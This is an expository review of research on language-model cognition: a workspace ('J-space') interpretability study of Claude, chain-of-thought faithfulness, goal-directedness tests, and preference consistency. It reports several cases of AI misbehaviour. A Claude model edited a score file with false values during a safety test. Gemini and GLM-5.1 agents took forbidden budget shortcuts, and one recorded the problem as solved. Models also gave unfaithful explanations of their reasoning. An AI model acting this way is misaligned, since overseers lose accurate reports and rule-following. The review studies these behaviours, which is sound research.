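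Two other experiments tested something closer to reasoning about means. In one, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "night". Before Claude began the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the line ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the planned ending had affected the word before it. In the other experiment, Claude read a record of its past choices between options A and B. Its last choice was A, and Claude read that the result had made it either happy or sad. It then had to consider whether to repeat that choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy result and "switch" after the sad one, and swapping these patterns reversed Claude's choice.

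In a workspace, many processes should be able to use the same information. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing Claude's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" as it answered prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. They usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so either Claude handles those concepts outside the J-space or the lens doesn't find the right pattern for them.

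### What Claude can do without the J-space

Claude can use the same fact with or without the J-space, depending on the task. In one experiment, researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four tasks, but only the first two depended on it.

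Sometimes a fact doesn't enter the J-space until a task calls for it. Claude can break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking how many characters are in a line. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't change where Claude broke its lines. This is a little like blindsight, in which people guess correctly using visual information they can't otherwise report.

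Gurnee and colleagues also tried to remove the J-space. For each token, across a range of layers, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words that Claude was about to say. They then gave Claude fourteen tasks.

| Task | Result of the strongest removal |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, judging sentiment, judging grammar, copying an answer from a passage | Almost no change |
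| Answering questions that need two steps | Close to zero |
| Trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing a sonnet | Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
| School mathematics, answering directly | A larger loss than with written steps |
| School mathematics, writing out the steps | A smaller loss than without them |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing does not. The results on two-step questions support this conclusion, but other results fit it less well. Exam questions and trivia both require knowledge, and trivia doesn't obviously take more reasoning. But Claude only has to pick an answer in the exam, while it has to produce one in the trivia quiz. J-lens vectors dispose the model to say certain words, so removing them might make the right words harder to produce even when the reasoning is intact.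 Keeping the vectors for words Claude was about to say reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

The researchers admit they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest one could define "automatic" tasks as those that don't need it. That would make their conclusion true by definition, so a separate test of which tasks are automatic would be better, such as how much practice the model has had.

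### Is it a global workspace?

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study. Dehaene and Naccache called it a landmark in consciousness research and were struck that training had produced something like a workspace without anyone designing one.

After an initial objection that nobody had shown ignition in the model, Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment. They gave Claude a blend of two country names in a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's internal state reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the state was close to one country or the other. The J-space begins to carry meaningful content at the same depth. This resembles ignition, but it doesn't show that different contents compete for entry, as they are thought to do in the brain.

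Patrick Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that one might make about the results:

- Claude has a privileged *set* of representations, each available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a unified *stream*, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has.
- The stream is a *workspace* in the full sense, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them.

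Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the set. There are some signs of a stream, including the limited capacity and the way earlier steps affect later ones. The network also has components, called attention heads, that copy J-space contents from one token to others. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have injected a thought into its mind, and then added a pattern such as "lightning". Disabling 1 per cent of the heads in the relevant layers reduced how often Claude named the injected thought from 54 to 9 per cent. Butlin and colleagues still consider the evidence inconclusive, because each head might handle only fragments of the J-space. As for the full workspace, Gurnee and colleagues accept that they haven't found separate modules. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), far more components read from and write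 to J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, in some places by a factor of about a hundred. This shows broad influence, but not broadcasting to every module.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no position on whether it is a global workspace. He and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights. They confirmed the results on translation between languages and found weaker effects when they changed what the model reported. The experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in their set-up or because the model was less capable. In two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda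 suspects that the questions were too easy, since a model might get from "France" to "Paris" without a separate step. Someone should repeat this experiment with harder questions, because it supports the claim about reasoning most directly.

The J-lens performed less well on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than a simpler method, the logit lens, did in all 11 layers tested. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 barely changed the result. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a J-space of this kind. The failure therefore limits how widely their findings apply, but it doesn't show that their findings about Claude are wrong.

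The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more fundamental objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. The lens finds whatever disposes a model to make reports. If a theory equates consciousness with availability for report, and reports are also the evidence for consciousness, the theory's predictions can never conflict with the evidence. Hoel considers such a theory trivial and unfalsifiable.

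This is a good reason not to treat the study as evidence that Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. It is a weaker objection to their claims about reasoning, because the "ant" pattern is defined as one that makes Claude more likely to say "ant", and that definition doesn't guarantee that inserting the pattern will make Claude say "6". Hoel himself accepts that the study is interesting on how reportable information helps with multi-step reasoning.

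Hoel also doubts that the workspace is a distinct stage. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space patterns fall into three blocks of layers, and Gurnee and colleagues identify the middle one as the workspace. They admit they chose its upper boundary partly after seeing the results. Hoel cites someone else's early analysis of open models, where the three blocks are unclear. Nanda's group found less tidy blocks in Qwen, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a broad difference between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images. So some division by depth seems common, but the sharp division into three may occur in only a few models. Izak Tait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, rejects the label "workspace" altogether because the study by Gurnee and colleagues shows only "workspace-like" features.

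### Is the written reasoning the deliberation?

Claude can also reason in writing, in a chain of thought. It can complete only a limited number of steps as a token passes through its layers, but it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there, much as someone with a poor memory can do long division on paper. This probably explains why removing the J-space did less harm to mathematics when the steps were written out.

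People's notes don't always record how they reached a conclusion, and a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may not either. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, it had presumably used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

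Both were models from early 2025, and a model can easily use a hint of this kind without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR made the hints more complicated, so that models had to do some work to extract the answer, and they nearly always did that work in the text. This suggests that a chain of thought is most reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem, and least reliable about influences that take no effort to follow.

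Claude's explanations can also describe a method it didn't use. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's writing and the method it used from practice in predicting text.

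People do this too, and psychologists call it confabulation. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they didn't notice, they readily explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

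Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment on Claude that looks surprisingly similar, though they designed it for another purpose. They first found which of two outcomes Claude preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the beginning of its answer so that it seemed to have chosen the other one. In 88 per cent of cases, Claude went on to argue for the choice it had not made. When they instead began its answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, Claude argued for it only 3 per cent of the time, and nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

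The comparison has limits. Most people in the photograph experiment seem not to have noticed the switch, whereas the word "BUT" appeared strongly in Claude's J-space just after the unwanted choice. Some part of the process registered a conflict that Claude didn't mention in its written answer. Language models also learn to continue a text consistently, so Claude may have defended the choice because it was already on the page, not because it was mistaken about what it preferred.

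Dehaene and Naccache note that people can introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking. A person can usually report the stages of a long calculation, but not how she recognised a friend's face. If METR's result holds for newer models, a model's written reasoning has similar strengths and weaknesses. On a hard problem, the chain of thought is part of the deliberation because later steps depend on it, but the model also does a good deal of computation before each word that it doesn't write out.

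People would want to know about some of that silent work. During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Someone reading the lens would have had some warning, though Nanda expects such readings to produce many false alarms too.

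### Present, absent and untested

Gurnee and colleagues found several features of conscious deliberation in Claude. It can report some intermediate results, carry them from one step to the next and use one result for many purposes. It also has some control over what it represents. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, although the copied text was unaffected. When they told Claude to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. People have the same trouble when someone tells them not to think of a white bear.

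Claude also seems to need the J-space to override an automatic response, as people need conscious access to a word they have just glimpsed to avoid using it in a word-completion task. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country.

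Claude also lacks the brain's loops, which can keep a thought going for as long as a person attends to it. Information passes through Claude's layers in one direction. Having many layers can partly substitute for loops, and so can writing a word and reading it back, but a written word carries far less information than an internal state. However, Claude can access its internal states from much earlier in a text, while people's working memory fades within seconds.

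In people, conscious thought and a sense of self almost always go together. Claude has no body that could give it pleasure or pain, and a conversation doesn't change the connections in its network, so it has no lasting memory of its own past. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time. Claude acquired the point of view of an assistant only when Anthropic trained it to act as one. The model already had a J-space before then, but the contents of that space did not consistently reflect any one character's reactions.

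Dehaene and Naccache suggest further tests that have yet to be done. One would check whether the J-space represents how confident the model is and what it does and doesn't know. In another, the model would have to notice a pattern across a whole sequence that conflicts with the pattern from one item to the next, which people can do only consciously. In a related experiment, the model learns that a list beginning with "violin" always ends with "river", and has to predict the last word. In preliminary results, removing the J-space makes this harder when other words come between the two, but not when they are next to each other.

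When the researchers removed part of the J-space and asked Claude to describe its stream of consciousness, its descriptions became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space evidently helps Claude write about experience, whether it is describing itself or someone else, so this result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

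There is also little evidence about how Claude weighs one means against another. The woman with a job offer in Alaska compared a flight with a ship and chose the ship because the flight was too expensive. Butlin and colleagues think that models might use the J-space to assess options in this way, but in the closest experiment, Claude either repeated its last choice or switched, depending on the previous result. A better test would be to give a model several means with different costs, look for those costs in the J-space, and see whether changing one of them changes the choice.

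## How do tests separate a model's pursuit of a goal from its ability?

If a model chose an inefficient method when a more efficient one would work, it might be unable to compare the two, or it might be able to but not do so. Its score would be the same either way, so researchers have to estimate the model's capability (what it can do when fully trying) separately from what it does.

A short remark before a task can lower a model's score without removing its ability, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put such remarks before a wide range of tasks and had a language model grade the answers. Five older models wrote shorter and worse answers when told the task was futile or meaningless. Encouragement, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, helped less consistently. The lower scores don't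 necessarily show a loss of motivation either, because a model could reasonably interpret one of the remarks, that there was "no point in trying hard", as permission to do less.

### Testing each skill alone

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares what a model achieved with what it could have achieved:

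GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

- R_actual is the model's average result on the task.
- R_random is the average result of choosing actions at random.
- R_full is the best average result possible for a system with the model's level of ability.

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance, so even a weak model can score 1.

Nobody can observe R_full directly, so Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into smaller ones and tested the model on each smaller task separately. All the tasks involve toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by about 10 per cent.

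- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** do the same and also build the towers, although a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work.
- **Combined:** plan and build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance.

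Suppose four blocks are 9, 8, 7 and 6 centimetres tall. The tallest two-block tower is 17 centimetres, and a random pair averages 15. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors over many attempts. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size. In one round, the errors might be −0.3, −0.8, +0.4 and +0.1, so the blocks seem to be 8.7, 7.2, 7.4 and 6.1 centimetres tall. The builder picks the two that seem tallest, which are actually 9 and 7 centimetres, so its tower is 16 centimetres tall.

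Say the average over 10,000 rounds is 16.8, while the towers the model actually built averaged 16.2. Then

GD = (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) ≈ 0.67

Another model might make larger errors, so that its simulated average is only 16.2. If its towers also average 16.2, it scores 1. The two models do equally well at the task, but only the first has ability it didn't use.

A model that measures too little can easily lose height by choosing a shorter block. If it measures each block once, the 7-centimetre block will seem taller than the 8-centimetre one about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent if it measures each nine times.

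### What the block tests found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short of the full score of 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though this could be due to chance. Several models reached a full score on cognitive effort.

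Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It took no more and built a worse pair of towers than it could have. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told which ones to build, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan, so their scores on that task were lower.

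The larger tasks involve longer texts, but length can't be the whole reason the models did worse on them. When the researchers had the Gemini models do the small tasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task, the models generally did better than on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still far below what its measuring ability allowed.

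The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that measured carelessly in both would seem to have little ability, and would get a high score for using all of it. Another possible objection is that the models lacked a separate ability, knowing when to use a skill. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to combine the steps, so the lack of this ability is probably not the main problem.

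A low score also doesn't show that a model chose badly overall, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers trained the model to keep its answers short, taking few measurements could be a fair compromise between that goal and the one in the prompt. The score does correct for ability, unlike the prediction-based score of MacDermott and colleagues. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but even they accept that this approach could in theory stop a system's limitations from distorting the result.

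### A key with no door

Another way to account for ability is to compare a model's behaviour on a hard task with its behaviour on an easier version. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the source of the key-and-door puzzle, includes such a comparison. Raghu Arghal and colleagues gave text maps of grids to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and asked it for one move at a time.

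The researchers showed the model the whole grid. When they tried hiding part of it, even the more capable GPT-5.1 backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. They left partly hidden grids out of the study because they could not have told whether a failure came from weak pursuit of the goal or from a lack of ability.

A move counted as optimal if it lay on a shortest route. In grids of 7 by 7 squares, 97.3 per cent of moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent in grids of 15 by 15. Walls had a larger effect, reducing the share from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in mazes with only one route to the goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no detectable difference. This pattern is what one would expect from a system that pursues the goal with limited ability.

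The researchers then added a key and a locked door. The model reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs but picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them.

Picking up the key adds no steps if it lies on a shortest route, so the model's non-optimal moves are better evidence that the key distracted it. These made up only about 3 per cent of all its moves, and 75 per cent of them went towards the key. Any step in a grid brings the agent either nearer to the key or further from it, so perhaps half of the non-optimal moves would have gone towards the key by chance.

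In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grids without the key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may have contributed, because it explained keys and doors even when the grid had no door, and stressed that the model must get the key before it can open one. Either way, inability is a poor explanation of the detours, because the model had solved the harder grid, which had a door, every time.

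### The map inside the model

A wrong move can also be a sensible response to a false belief, like the gin drinker's. To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its internal activity just before it began its written reasoning, and trained a probe to predict from that activity whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

The probe was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. A simpler probe, which could only take a weighted sum of the model's activity, was right 39 per cent of the time, so the model probably doesn't store the map in a simple form. The better probe seldom missed the goal but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest grids.

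The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This is plausible, but the decoded map is an unreliable record of what the model believed. On the decoded map, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, compared with about 87 per cent in the real grid. Most moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid, so the mistake was often the probe's and not the model's. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

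Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using the model's activity from before it reasoned, and 66.5 per cent using activity from afterwards. Guessing would give 25 per cent. For runs of five moves or more, the probe was more accurate with the activity from before the reasoning, but it still got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Guessing each move separately would give 0.1 per cent, but routes often continue in a straight line, so a probe could beat that figure without detecting a plan.

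The probe's accuracy in decoding the map also fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned. The reasoning may replace a rough picture of the whole grid with a decision about the next step.

Decoding a map or a plan from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. To test for use, the researchers took the activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and inserted it into a single layer. The model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. They could change it only by replacing the activity in all layers at once. A similar test succeeded with the Sokoban network, so the evidence that a decoded plan guides action is much stronger for that network.

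### Detecting goal-directedness from internal activity

These probes look for a particular map or plan. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness without knowing the goal. They propose that a goal-directed system should do nearly as well as possible by some simple reward, and count a reward as simple if it is sparse, meaning that only a few states or steps carry any. One of their scores for a policy π is

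G(π) = P(π, if it suits a random sparse reward) / P(π, if it suits a random dense reward)

A dense reward function gives some reward in every state or at every step. Calculating the probabilities behind the score G directly is impractical, so researchers train a classifier on equal numbers of sparse-reward and dense-reward policies. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy is a sparse-reward one, then G = p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

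Xu and Rivera tried something similar on a language model, training copies of Llama 2 7B on school mathematics. Some copies learned from every token of each text, and others from a single token chosen at random. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart by their internal activity, and could still do so when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies that had learned from ten tokens between the other two.

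Internal activity therefore carries traces of how a model learned, but having such traces is far from having a goal. A copy that learns from one random token gets the same kind of instruction as the other copies, only less of it, and this doesn't obviously give it a goal.

A test with a simulated taxi also went badly. Xu and Rivera took programs that had learned to drive the taxi and changed 70 to 80 of their decisions so that it got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the altered programs about as goal-directed as before. The classifiers may have been detecting how often the taxi stayed where it was. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that such classifiers are hard to check because there is no agreed set of goal-directed systems to test them on.

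Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal states. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the networks' weights could not tell which task a network had learned. A network's activity is probably easier to interpret than its weights, so this doesn't refute Xu and Rivera. But copies of one model are unusually alike, and nobody has shown that Xu and Rivera's classifier would work on a different model.

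### Useful steps that the rules forbid

An agent that has to follow rules as well as complete a task may leave the task unfinished even though it is able to finish it and is pursuing its ends well. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, measured how often agents take a useful step that their instructions forbid. They were partly interested in instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, help with so many ends that capable agents will tend to adopt them.

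Researchers gave ten models seven tasks in simulated computer workspaces. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never suggested. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. A program checked the state of the workspace and recorded separately whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had taken the shortcut.

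Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, which makes 1,680 runs in all, or 210 for each condition.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
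| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent, including 18 in which the rules permitted it. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, the rate was 2 per cent. Blocking the official route raised the rate to 17.6 per cent, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. When the official route was open, the agents completed 98.9 per cent of valid runs, so they did not usually need the shortcut.

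In the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, which are the most informative about means and ends, agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. Rats show a similar sensitivity to what an action is good for when they press less for a pellet they have come to dislike. Describing the task to the agents as critical made no difference.

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs and together accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the cases, so different tasks could give quite different rates.

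Ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases. With the help of language models, the researchers reviewed all 86 and judged that 83 were real shortcuts and three were probably scoring errors. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the relevant rule or limit. But opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. The agents also don't seem to have behaved well only because they recognised a test. They clearly mentioned that they might be in one in just 11 of the 1,680 runs, though they may have suspected it in others without writing it down.

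In one blocked version of the budget task, both GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 made the permitted savings and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported that it needed approval from the finance department and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and recorded the problem as solved. A test that measured only task completion would rank GLM-5.1 higher, but GPT-5.5 chose well if following the rules was one of its goals.

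The researchers also tried to reduce shortcuts in the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: adding a general reminder to report obstacles, stating the specific rule in the prompt, and giving the agent an accepted way to report that it was stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from seven of its nine runs to one or none, depending on the change. Gemini 3 Flash went only from six to three or four, and most of the remaining cases were in the budget task, where a transfer would solve the problem at once.

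## Do language models make consistent choices and act on them?

The agents in the previous tests got their goals from a prompt, and researchers measured how well they pursued them. An agent can also fail by having conflicting preferences, like the coffee drinker who pays to end up back where they started, or by working out what to do and then doing something else, like the guest singing on the windowsill. Researchers have looked for both failures in language models.

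### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and counted the answers.

A model doesn't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a quantity that varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

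P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability: 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.84 and 2 becomes 0.98. If the averages are 2 for x and 1 for y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If the fitted utilities also predict the model's choices well, its preferences are close to consistent.

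The researchers checked for cycles directly by taking three outcomes at a time. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether the models' choices agreed with expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 for a model and getting $100 has a utility of 1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5. (The model may still prefer a certain $50 to the gamble, since the utility of $50 can be above 0.5.) Another test checked whether models valued situations according to what they lead to. If one situation leads to a good result 70 per cent of the time and another does so 20 per cent of the time, their utilities should reflect these chances. More capable models fit the theory better on both tests. The agreement on the second test disappeared when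 the researchers put unrealistic probabilities into the calculation, so it probably depended on what the models had learned about the world.

Consistency therefore rose with scale, at least among models of that period, such as GPT-4o. But the method can't detect every kind of inconsistency. A model with a preferential gap, like the agent that prefers neither the Fabergé egg nor the album, still has to answer "A" or "B". Averaging over the two orders can also hide how much a model's choices depend on the order. Suppose a model always chooses the parrot when it is option A, but only 40 per cent of the time when it is option B. The average is 70 per cent, so the model gets the same utilities as one that chooses the parrot 70 per cent of the time in either position.

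### Prices, personas and irrelevant details

Economists have an older test of consistency, based on what people buy. Suppose apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, and a shopper spends $10 on four apples and two loaves. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $8. Her first choice suggests that she prefers the first basket, and her second suggests the opposite.

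She breaks the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which also covers longer chains of purchases. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some well-behaved utility function fits a set of purchases if and only if they obey this axiom. Economists often score violations by how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove the conflict. This shopper scores 0.8, where 1 is perfectly consistent.

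*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that in 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. Its average consistency scores were above 0.997, higher than people's in similar experiments. But with only two goods and fairly few budgets, the model had few chances to make inconsistent choices. In a later study, telling a model to act as an "economist" or a "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially less consistent.

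Newer tests show the same mixture. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applied six tests, including transitivity and continuity, to models' choices among risky investments. The models accepted more risk only for a higher average return, as textbook investors do, and responded coherently to the economic content of their choices. But their choices also changed with economically irrelevant features of the question. Such a model might pass every test in one wording and still choose inconsistently when someone rephrases the question.

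Numerical answers can conflict too. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, she should be indifferent between the lamp and the clock plus $10. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for judgments of this kind about a person's preferences, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. These were estimates of what someone else wants, so they don't show that the models' own preferences conflict. But the inconsistency matters for an agent that shops on a user's behalf, because what it buys may depend on which question it uses to estimate the user's preferences.

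### Do models work for what they prefer?

Mazeika and colleagues found some disturbing utilities. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Whether this is dangerous depends partly on whether a model acts on such preferences. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But these questions also asked the models only to state a choice, not to act on it.

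Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, would work for the outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Three other language models compared pairs of entries without seeing what was at stake.

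| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the result |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high instead of low | 51.2% |
| An added plea to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the models' work. The models may not have treated the sponsor as real, but their work got worse when the outcome was harmful, so what the sponsor would fund did affect their work. The pleas worked partly by making the entries longer, and the judges tended to like longer entries. This weakens the comparison with the pleas, but it doesn't explain why a preferred outcome had no effect.

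If a model aimed to save those lives and believed that a better essay would help, its indifference would be a serious failure to take the means to its end. A simpler explanation is that its ranking never reflected an end, just as a judge at an art competition can rank the paintings consistently without wanting to own any of them.

### Stating one action and taking another

The competition did not show what the models thought they should do. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) resolved this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* by having a model write down what it should do. Google's Gemma 2 had 50 presses to collect as much as possible from a row of buttons with different average payouts. It had to balance pressing buttons that had paid well against trying others that might pay more. One standard rule scores each button by its average payout so far, plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the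 agent has pressed it. The agent should press the button with the highest score, which means trying every button at least once.

The researchers told the largest version of Gemma 2 to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. But in those cases it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried.

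This resembles means-end incoherence. The prompt gives the model an end, and the model writes down which action best serves that end but then takes a different one. The match isn't exact, because the guest in the burning hotel believed that the window was his *only* escape, while the right button is just the best of several. The model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces its answer.

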